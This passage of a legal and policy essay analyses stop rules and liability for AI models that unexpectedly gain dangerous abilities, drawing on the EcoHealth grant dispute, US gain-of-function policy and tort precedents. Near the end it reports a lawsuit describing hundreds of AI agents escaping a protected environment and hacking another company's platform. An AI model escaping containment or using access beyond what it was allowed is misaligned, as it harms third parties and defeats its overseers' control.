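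EcoHealth replied that it had already described the same experiment in its fourth-year report, in April 2018, and that NIH had raised no concerns. It also disputed the measurement, because the laboratory had counted copies of the virus's genetic material, which include copies from dead virus. Virologists normally measure growth by the amount of infectious virus. EcoHealth added that the early difference had disappeared by the end of the experiment, and that the test had used few mice.

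The measurement argument deserves to be taken seriously because NIAID set a threshold of a factor of ten without specifying what to count or when. The Inspector General's auditors did not try to settle the scientific question.

EcoHealth's argument about timing is much weaker. The auditors agreed with NIH that reporting a result in an annual progress report is not immediate notification. They also found that NIH had never defined how, or how quickly, EcoHealth should notify it, and recommended that NIH do so. EcoHealth could fairly complain about the missing deadline, but it could not sensibly read "immediately" to mean that it could wait for the next annual report.

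It also matters whether the two reports described one experiment or two. If EcoHealth was right that the work dated from the fourth year, it took place when NIH had accidentally left the condition out of the award, though HHS maintains that the condition still applied. NIH's experts thought the reports more likely than not described different experiments, and in November 2021 they asked for the original laboratory notebooks to check. EcoHealth did not have the notebooks, so it forwarded the request to Wuhan, but it never received them.

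EcoHealth blamed political tension between the United States and China, and pointed out that NIH had asked 18 months after cutting off the project's funding. But HHS found that EcoHealth's agreement with the Wuhan institute lacked a required clause giving EcoHealth and auditors access to the institute's records. An AI developer that pays a contractor to test a model should secure access to the original results before the tests begin.

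### The sanctions

NIH ended the Wuhan institute's part of the grant in August 2022, and in September 2023 HHS barred the institute from federal funding for ten years. HHS suspended EcoHealth in May 2024. On 17 January 2025 it barred EcoHealth and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years, according to the House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025).

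Besides the tenfold rule, HHS cited the late report, the missing records and statements it considered inaccurate. EcoHealth had said that NIH's computer system locked it out when it tried to submit the report in 2019. In a forensic review, NIH found no such lockout and counted 72 days on which EcoHealth had used the system. Democrats on the House subcommittee investigating the pandemic rejected the claim that EcoHealth had caused the pandemic, but they also concluded that its conduct was questionable and that it had not adequately monitored virus growth in Wuhan.

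EcoHealth dismissed Daszak that January and offered to accept an independent monitor and give up research on engineered viruses. HHS decided that these changes came too late to be convincing. The ban began more than five and a half years after the fifth research year ended, so it could not help officials decide whether the experiments should continue, though it may deter other grant recipients.

### Boston University in 2022

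In October 2022, researchers at Boston University posted a paper about a hybrid of two variants of the COVID-19 virus, the original and Omicron. The hybrid killed 80% of the mice infected with it. The original variant had killed all the mice infected with it, while Omicron had caused only mild illness. Because the hybrid was less deadly than one parent and much more deadly than the other, a rule that referred only to "the parent" would not have settled whether the researchers had made a virus more dangerous.

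NIAID said that the researchers had not told it about these particular experiments. The university said it did not have to notify NIAID, because its own biosafety committee and the city's health authority had approved the work and it had not used NIAID money to pay for the experiments. The grant had supported some of the laboratory tools. The two sides disagreed partly about the science and partly about whether that support required the university to give notice. A clearer rule could have settled the question of notice in advance.

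The government's biosecurity advisers were already considering changes. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) report that the advisers proposed extending reviews beyond pathogens with a high fatality rate, because COVID-19 had killed so many people by spreading widely. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had wanted tighter rules since the ferret studies, welcomed parts of the draft but thought it left a lot unaddressed.

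### The 2025 order and the 2026 policy

The government adopted a broader policy in 2024, but review still depended on what researchers could reasonably anticipate. Institutions had prepared for the policy to take effect on 6 May 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* explains that President Trump signed an executive order on 5 May calling for a replacement policy within 120 days and an immediate end to federal funding of "dangerous gain-of-function research".

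NIH's notice gave institutions only 12 days, until 30 June, to check all their projects, according to Elliott (2025). 虎嗅网's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects stopped, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The replacement policy took more than 14 months.

That policy, which the United States Government (2026) issued on 20 July, bars federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more harmful or more transmissible. The ban applies only if the research could also cause significant harm to society. Because the definition includes results that researchers did not seek, it covers surprises that the earlier review systems missed.

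If federally funded work may meet this definition at any point, the lead scientist must halt it immediately and notify the funding agency and the institution within 24 hours. The scientist and the institution can lose their current funding and up to five years of eligibility if they fail to "recognize and report" an unanticipated result. This makes scientists responsible for what they should have noticed, as a constructive knowledge standard would. But the policy, like Article 52 of the EU's AI Act, does not clearly start the notification period at discovery.

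The government can enforce these duties mainly by withholding funding. Institutions that receive federal funds for biology must report privately funded work of this kind every year, but the policy only encourages laboratories without such funds to adopt similar checks.

*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), from HHS's preparedness office, ASPR, describes the policy as a "single, clear standard", but many scientists disagree. In SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, Lipsitch says that officials could apply the policy too permissively or too restrictively. Biosecurity expert Gigi Gronvall thinks the policy's purpose is to discourage all research on infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology warns that shutting down such broad categories of work would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.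 Its chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, would prefer to spend money on safer facilities and training, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

The suspended projects support the complaint about breadth. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) kept them on hold until the agency had detailed requirements in place. Agencies had until mid-November 2026 to publish their guidance, so a tuberculosis project that stopped in July 2025 could have waited 16 months only to learn the rules for restarting.

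### Writing a stop rule for AI models

Before training, a developer and a regulator could agree on a stop rule like the one NIAID and EcoHealth agreed on. Besides a test and a triggering score, they would need to specify exactly what to measure, which model to compare the new one with, and a reporting deadline in hours. EcoHealth's agreement contained a number but omitted these details, which left much room for dispute.

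If the rule compared each model only with its predecessor, danger could build up gradually. Three successive eightfold improvements would each stay under a tenfold limit, but together they would be a 512-fold increase. The rule should therefore also compare each model with a fixed baseline.

A fixed number can become outdated. Wolinetz (2024) told the Senate that oversight should be flexible because policy seldom moves as quickly as science. A fixed number would also miss dangers that nobody thought to measure, as it probably would have with mousepox. The law could address this by using a broad definition of danger to trigger a duty to consult the regulator, and a measured result to trigger an automatic halt. The 2026 policy instead imposes an immediate halt and a possible five-year ban based on a definition that specialists find hard to apply.

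### The example model

Suppose the developer predicted that novices using the example model would complete 20% of a fixed set of harmless laboratory planning tasks, and agreed to treat any result above 30% as a trigger. In the tests on 1 May, the novices complete 45%.

| Rule modelled on | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| The 2017 review system | Nothing automatic, because the forecast was below the threshold |
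| EcoHealth's 2016 condition | Stop work with the model and send the data, with no stated deadline |
| EcoHealth's 2018 condition | Report "immediately", while work may continue |
| The 2026 policy | Stop at once and report by 2 May |

If the developer treated an annual report as sufficient notice, and the next one was due on 31 January, the regulator might not learn of the result for nine months. None of the four rules would expressly require better security at the three storage sites, so the law would have to add that duty.

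The distilled version raises the same problem as the Boston hybrid. If novices using it complete 35% of the tasks, it is weaker than the full model, but it may still be far more capable than any small model the developer had released before. A rule that compared it only with the full model would allow it to stay on the market, whereas the fixed 30% limit would require the developer to act.

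## Liability for training done before the danger was known

Under current American and European law, a developer that lawfully trained a model and forecast in good faith that it would be safe would rarely be liable for the training alone, even if someone later used the model to cause serious harm. The developer is much more likely to be liable for what it did once it knew, or should have known, what the model could do. Legislatures can go further, and have sometimes made companies pay for conduct that was legal at the time.

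### Compensation, penalties and crime

People injured by a model can sue for compensation under tort law, the body of law on civil wrongs, without showing that the developer broke an AI statute. A developer that complied with such a statute can therefore still be sued. Fines under laws such as California's SB 53 go to the state, not to the people injured, and *Simple summary of AI Safety laws* notes that any damages would come separately, through existing liability law.

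Serious crimes usually require proof of a guilty state of mind, such as intent, knowledge or recklessness. A careful but wrong forecast is none of these. A developer could still commit a crime later, for example by lying to federal investigators after learning about the danger.

The Trump administration prefers existing liability law to new safety rules. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks support this approach. But few precedents establish how careful a developer must be or how courts should divide responsibility between the developer and the user. On 9 October the administration's AI task force told companies to disclose incidents immediately and threatened unspecified consequences.

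### What a careful developer would have foreseen

Most claims would probably allege negligence. The injured person must prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused the injury. Courts judge the developer's care by what a reasonable developer would have known and done at the time.

The American judge Learned Hand expressed the idea as a formula in 1947. A precaution is required if its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

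B < P × L.

Courts rarely put real numbers into the formula, but it shows why a surprising test result matters so much. The test sharply raises the developer's estimate of P, while the cost of securing the weights may not change.

It is harder to say exactly what the developer had to foresee. Companies have warned for years that advanced models might help people make biological weapons, so a court could find that kind of harm foreseeable in general. The developer would reply that it had good reasons to expect this particular model to be harmless. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that courts could use training compute as an indicator of foreseeability. This would favour a developer whose model was much smaller than existing models known to be safe, though less so if the developer had added a lot of post-training.

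The developer could also argue that a criminal who misused the model was the real cause of the harm. Courts sometimes accept this, but the argument is weak when the developer neglected a precaution meant to prevent that very crime. For example, a company that left dangerous weights poorly protected would struggle to argue that their theft was an unrelated event.

The English case *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1994) is a useful comparison because the defendant, a tannery, learned of the danger only after its cleaning solvent had escaped. The tannery repeatedly spilled small amounts of the solvent until 1976, and it seeped into the groundwater and reached a water company's borehole 1.3 miles away. Under standards adopted later, the water was unfit to supply, and the water company spent about £1 million replacing the source.

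The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, decided that the tannery did not have to pay because a reasonable supervisor before 1976 would not have foreseen that the spills could contaminate the borehole. The water company also argued that the tannery was liable for solvent that was still spreading from under its site after the problem was known. Lord Goff rejected that argument because the solvent was by then beyond the tannery's control.

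On the same reasoning, a developer would not be liable for publishing weights if nobody could have foreseen the danger, even if people kept copying them after the danger was discovered. But the developer can still isolate or delete weights on its own servers, so it could not rely on *Cambridge Water* to excuse leaving those copies exposed.

### Strict liability and knowledge acquired later

Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable despite having taken reasonable care. American courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities such as blasting with explosives. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law by the American Law Institute, an activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common use.

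Even this kind of strict liability therefore depends partly on foresight. If a model was forecast to stay well below every capability threshold, its developer would deny that training it created a highly significant risk. A claimant might do better by describing the activity as training frontier models in general, since developers know that their forecasts sometimes fail. Courts have usually been cautious about extending this liability to new activities, so a claimant could not count on winning.

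New Jersey briefly adopted a much stricter rule for products. In *Beshada v. Johns-Manville* (1982), asbestos makers argued that they could not have warned people about dangers that nobody could have discovered at the time. The state's supreme court barred this defence and treated them as though they had known. It thought that manufacturers were better able than victims to bear the cost, that liability would encourage safety research, and that trials about what scientists could have known decades earlier would be expensive and confusing.

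Two years later the same court largely retreated from *Beshada* in *Feldman v. Lederle Laboratories* (1984), a case about an antibiotic that had discoloured a child's teeth. The court decided that a manufacturer's duty to warn depends on what it knew or should have known when it distributed the product, and limited *Beshada* to its own circumstances. But it required the manufacturer to prove that the information had not been reasonably available.

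The *Feldman* rule would suit unexpected crossings well because the developer holds the training records, forecasts and test results, and an injured person would struggle to show what the developer could have discovered. A developer that had made a documented forecast and tested properly could meet its burden of proof, but this would be much harder for one that had run no tests.

The AI LEAD Act, as introduced in the U.S. Senate, also focuses on the time of sale, but it puts the burden of proof on the claimant. Someone alleging a defective design would normally have to prove that a reasonable alternative could have reduced a foreseeable risk. For a hosted model, that alternative might be a filter that blocks questions about weapons. The claimant would have to show that the filter was practical and that the developer should have seen the need for it, probably without seeing any of the developer's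 test results.

### Warnings and recalls after release

A product that met every standard on the day of sale can still create duties later. The *Feldman* court said that a manufacturer that learns of a danger may have to take reasonable steps to tell people who already have the product. The Institute's *Restatement* on product liability supports such a duty when all of these conditions hold:

- the seller knows or should know that the product poses a substantial risk of harm
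- it can identify the people who need a warning, and they probably don't know about the risk
- it can communicate the warning effectively, and they can act on it
- the risk is great enough to justify the burden of giving a warning

A developer could easily meet these conditions for business customers who use a model through its servers. If it has published the weights, though, it may not know who downloaded them, and criminals could learn from a public warning which model to look for. It could instead warn known recipients and hosting sites confidentially and leave out details of the dangerous ability.

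Under the *Restatement*, a seller generally has to recall a product only if a statute or regulation requires it, though a seller that starts a recall voluntarily must carry it out with reasonable care. American tort law therefore gives the developer a stronger duty to warn people about the model than to take it off the market. This is too lenient for a hosted model, because the developer can withdraw it within hours and at far less cost than a car recall.

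### Laws that charge for past conduct

Congress made companies pay for old pollution through the Superfund law of 1980. The law makes several groups responsible for cleaning up hazardous waste, including companies that arranged for its disposal and the present owners of the site. They can be liable even if they took reasonable care and broke no law at the time. One company may have to pay the whole cost if the harm can't be divided among those responsible.

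In *United States v. Northeastern Pharmaceutical & Chemical Co.* (1986), a federal appeals court applied the Superfund law to a company whose waste had been buried on a Missouri farm in 1971, nine years before the law existed. The court reasoned that Congress had clearly meant the law to cover past disposal and could rationally make those who had created and profited from the waste pay for removing it.

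An AI law similar to Superfund could make developers pay to secure or monitor dangerous models they had trained years earlier. It could also make them pay for defences, such as patching software that a published model had learned to attack. But Superfund covers cleaning up sites and repairing natural resources, not personal injuries. Nobody can remove every copy of a published model the way waste can be dug up, so payments from an AI fund could continue indefinitely.

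American courts presume that a new law does not increase liability for past conduct. In *Landgraf v. USI Film Products* (1994), an employee who had been sexually harassed sought damages that Congress had authorised only after the harassment. The Supreme Court refused to award them because Congress had not clearly said that the remedy covered earlier conduct. The Court also warned that retroactive punitive damages, which punish a defendant instead of compensating a victim, would raise a serious constitutional question.

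A law can be unconstitutional even if it clearly applies to past conduct. Eastern Enterprises had left the coal business in 1965, but a 1992 law required it to help pay for retired miners' health care, at a likely cost of $50 million to $100 million. In *Eastern Enterprises v. Apfel* (1998), five of the nine justices found this requirement unconstitutional, but they disagreed about why. Four considered it an unlawful taking of property, because the law imposed a severe and disproportionate burden on a few companies that could not have anticipated it. Justice Kennedy thought it violated due process. Because no single reason had a majority, the limit on retroactive liability remains uncertain.

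A company training an AI model now would have difficulty arguing that it never expected a liability law, because AI developers' own executives have warned of catastrophic harm and Congress had several liability bills before it in 2026. A company would have a stronger case if a law passed in 2030 charged it billions of dollars for a small model it had published in 2023 and no longer controlled.

The U.S. Constitution bars Congress and the states from making past conduct a crime or increasing the punishment for it. The European Convention on Human Rights has a similar rule. If Congress made it a crime next year to store a dangerous model without adequate protection, prosecutors could charge developers who kept doing so after the law took effect, but they could not charge them under that law for having trained the model or stored it carelessly before then.

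The timing of the harm matters too. Suppose a developer trains a model in 2026, a strict liability law takes effect in 2027, and the model injures someone in 2028. If the developer was still running the model, it could have changed its conduct after the law took effect. If it had published the weights in 2026 and done nothing since, liability would rest only on conduct from before the law. Congress should therefore state expressly whether a liability law covers models already released.

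### The European Union's new product liability rules

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. People can claim for death, injury, damage to property and lost data without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must show that the product was defective and caused the damage. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt.

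Manufacturers can defend themselves by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is objective, so a developer can't rely on its own ignorance if the necessary knowledge was available elsewhere. The relevant time includes the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product. If nobody could have found a defect in April but a new test could reveal it in May, a developer that still controlled the model in May would lose this protection.

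A manufacturer can usually also escape liability by showing that a defect probably did not exist when it released the product. The directive removes that defence for defects caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within the manufacturer's control. A company that adds a dangerous ability through post-training can't defend itself by proving that the original release was safe. Control can include the ability to supply updates, so a developer might retain control even after customers have downloaded a model.

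The defence for undiscoverable defects may be narrower than developers hope. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English court considered the same defence in the older directive. Patients had caught hepatitis C from blood transfusions when nobody could screen individual bags for the virus. The court rejected the defence because suppliers already knew that some bags were infected, though not which ones. Developers similarly know that models sometimes have unexpected abilities, even when no test shows which model has which ability. The decision does not bind EU courts, but a claimant would cite it.

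Defining the defect would also be difficult. The claimant would have to show that the model lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, perhaps because it gave weapons advice without adequate filters, and not just that it performed better than forecast. A developer is also not liable under the directive for a product it never put on the market, so claims over the theft of an unreleased model would normally fall under national negligence law.

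The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have made such negligence claims easier to prove by letting courts order disclosure of training and operational data and presume causation in some cases, according to AI Standard of Care. The European Commission withdrew the proposal in February 2025, saying it foresaw no agreement. The Product Liability Directive has its own rules on disclosure and presumptions, but these apply only to claims under that directive.

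### Gabriel Weil's case for strict liability

In *The Pros and Cons of California’s Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law*, the law professor Gabriel Weil (2024) praised the bill as an important first step but argued that it fell short. He argued that creators of frontier models should be strictly liable, meaning that they would have to pay for harm from their models even if they had been careful.

Strict liability would remove much of the argument about what the developer should have known. Under negligence, a developer can benefit from not finding out that its model is dangerous, as long as no one can prove in court that it should have looked. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm either way, so it has a reason to test early and help prevent that harm. Strict liability would also affect decisions that courts struggle to review, such as whether to train a risky model at all.

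Ordinary damages give too little incentive to avoid the worst disasters. A company worth $100 billion can't pay for $1 trillion of harm, and after a large enough catastrophe there might be no working court to order payment. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil therefore proposes punitive damages in smaller cases, where a court can still make the developer pay. The award would reflect how likely the same conduct was to cause a disaster too large to compensate, and the claimant would not have to prove malice or recklessness. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance.

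Suppose a release had a 10% chance of causing $100 million of harm that a court could remedy, and a 0.01% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The expected loss from the catastrophe is

0.0001 × $1 trillion = $100 million.

Because the smaller harm would happen only one time in ten, the punitive award in that case would need to be

$100 million ÷ 0.1 = $1 billion.

The developer would pay $1.1 billion in all, which would make it take account of the catastrophe in advance. But a court would have to estimate an extremely small probability from very little evidence. If the chance of catastrophe were 0.1% instead, the punitive award would be $10 billion, and reasonable experts could easily disagree that much about the probability.

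The Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. The award here is ten times the compensation, and with the higher probability it would be a hundred times. Courts have sometimes considered the harm that conduct could have caused, which helps Weil's case, but the award would still be hard to justify if the developer had been careful and was honestly surprised. Strict liability for actual harm, with compulsory insurance, seems more practical.

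### Model bills and proposals in Congress

The Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, has published a model bill that states could copy. The bill would make frontier developers strictly liable for catastrophic harm, and victims would not have to prove negligence, a defect or the absence of human control. It would cover models derived from published weights for five years after their release. Victims would have six years to sue after discovering their injury, and developers could not shift the cost to others by contract.

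The five-year rule is a reasonable compromise for published weights, which nobody can recall. A developer would have to consider what others might do with its model before publishing it, but would not be responsible forever. Still, fine-tuning methods can improve a lot in five years, and the developer would bear the risk of methods that did not exist when it released the model.

A product liability bill from the Future of Life Institute treats the developer as the manufacturer unless someone else alters the model substantially and unforeseeably. Courts would consider the developer's testing before release when deciding whether a model was defective. A developer that tested thoroughly but missed an ability would therefore have a stronger defense than one that skipped testing.

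The liability clause in the draft SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, covers only models' unintended actions against third parties. An AI agent that breaks into another company's computers during a test fits that description. The clause applies less clearly when a person asks a model how to grow a pathogen and then uses the answer, because the person takes the harmful action. A developer whose model unexpectedly gains dangerous abilities in biology could therefore fall outside the clause, even though biological weapons are among the dangers that most worry legislators. Congress could fix this by also covering harm that a model's dangerous abilities make substantially easier to cause.

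Other proposals also focus on agents. A bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make both developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking by AI agents (Graham 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Its supporters argue that this would give companies more reason to prevent such attacks, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*).

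LawAI recommends that Congress create duties to test for emergent capabilities and to monitor, report and respond to harm after release. It also supports joint and several liability, under which a victim can collect full damages from any one of the responsible companies. A duty to test would make negligence easier to judge.

### The nonprofits' suit to stop development

The nonprofits Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI asked a California court on 12 November 2026 to stop the leading AI companies before their models cause a catastrophe. Their *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies as defendants.

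The complaint begins with an incident in July, when hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a supposedly protected environment and hacked another company's platform, which OpenAI discovered only days later. The plaintiffs argue that the companies are endangering public health and interfering with other people's property, including their computer systems. According to Swenson's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new models. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) adds that the complaint treats developing superintelligence and self-improving AI as unlawful practices. The day after the filing, no defendant had responded and no court had ruled.

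A suit under California's unfair competition law avoids the question of what a company knew during training because it concerns future conduct. Courts can order the company to stop a practice or return money, but not to pay ordinary damages. A company that trained a model in January, before the danger was known, could still have to stop using it in June.

The plaintiffs first have to show that the companies' conduct cost them money or property. They say they diverted resources from other work to deal with the danger. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, so the claim is plausible. Persuading a judge to freeze an entire industry under a general unfair competition law will be much harder. A court could more easily justify and enforce a narrower order, such as one stopping the release of a particular model after a failed test.

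The complaint also quotes the executives' own warnings. These could matter more in later compensation cases than in this one, because a company that has publicly predicted catastrophic misuse can't easily call such misuse unforeseeable.

### Judging the example developer

Suppose the example is set in 2027, and the developer had put the chance of an unexpected crossing at 2%. Suppose theft of a dangerous model would cause $1 billion of harm on average, and releasing a dangerous distilled version would have a 5% chance of causing the same loss. The table applies Hand's formula using these figures, the theft risks assumed earlier for ordinary and stronger security, and assumed costs.

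| Decision | Expected harm avoided | Cost of the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March: strong security for two months | 0.55% × 2% × $1 billion = $110,000 | $2 million |
| 15 April: test the full model before releasing the distilled version | 2% × 5% × $1 billion = $1 million | $300,000 |
| 1 May: interim security for 30 days | 0.25% × $1 billion = $2.5 million | $200,000 |

On these figures, the developer was not negligent when it started training in January with a careful forecast, or when it stored the weights under ordinary security in March. But the conclusion about March depends heavily on the size of the possible harm. If a theft would cause more than about $18 billion in harm, strong security was worth its cost from the beginning. A 2% chance may therefore not excuse ordinary storage for a developer working on abilities that could contribute to a pandemic.

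The April release is much harder to defend, because the developer had not tested the full model despite the engineer's remark five days earlier. A fairly cheap test would probably have revealed the danger, so a court could well find negligence. Under the EU directive, the developer would have trouble arguing that the defect was undiscoverable in April, since it found the ability when it tested the full model two weeks later.

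From 1 May the developer knows enough that doing nothing would be hard to excuse. If it leaves all three copies exposed or ignores the distilled version, a court could find that recklessness caused any resulting harm and add punitive damages. Not having known of the danger in January would be no defence to harm caused by those failures.

### Encouraging developers to look

Liability can make models safer, as Lawfare argues, because the prospect of damages or costly settlements gives companies a reason to adopt better practices. But as with constructive knowledge, it can also discourage testing, because a developer's own records can be used as evidence against it. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that good documentation reduces the legal exposure of responsible developers, using examples from aviation, nuclear energy and other fields. This is probably true of a developer that tests carefully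 and acts on the results, but it is less reassuring to one that has just discovered an embarrassing mistake.

LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* says that OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a software distribution service, and suggests that uncertainty about the scope of the duty to report may be part of the reason. It recommends stronger incentives for voluntary reports and a broader reading of the duty.

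A safe harbour, which protects a company from some legal consequences if it meets stated conditions, could provide such an incentive. The US Environmental Protection Agency cancels much of the penalty for some violations if a company finds them itself, discloses them within 21 days and corrects them promptly. It can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the rules, and it excludes violations that caused serious actual harm. The US Federal Aviation Administration waives penalties for many accidental violations if the pilot reports them within 10 days, but not for accidents or crimes.

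Broader protection would be dangerous. The RISE Act, a Senate bill by Cynthia Lummis, would shield AI developers from some lawsuits if they published information about their models and updated it within 30 days of discovering a significant new failure (VentureBeat, 2025). Publishing useful information deserves some reward, but people injured by a model could lose compensation because its developer had filed the right documents. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), reviewing a developer's policy proposals, argues that liability for severe harm, without a blanket safe harbour, would give the other obligations their consequences.

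A better safe harbour would protect the developer from fines and punitive damages for the period before the discovery, but still let victims claim compensation. American courts already refuse to treat safety improvements made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence. Congress could extend that rule to a developer's prompt report and emergency security measures, so that reporting would not strengthen the case against the developer. The rule would still let claimants obtain the underlying test results, because otherwise a developer could hide them by attaching them to a report.

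The example developer would have to report by 4 May, secure every copy, preserve its access logs and finish testing the distilled version by 15 May. It would then pay no penalty for the two months of ordinary storage, which was a reasonable choice at the time. It would lose this protection if it had concealed an earlier warning or skipped a test that the law required before the April release.
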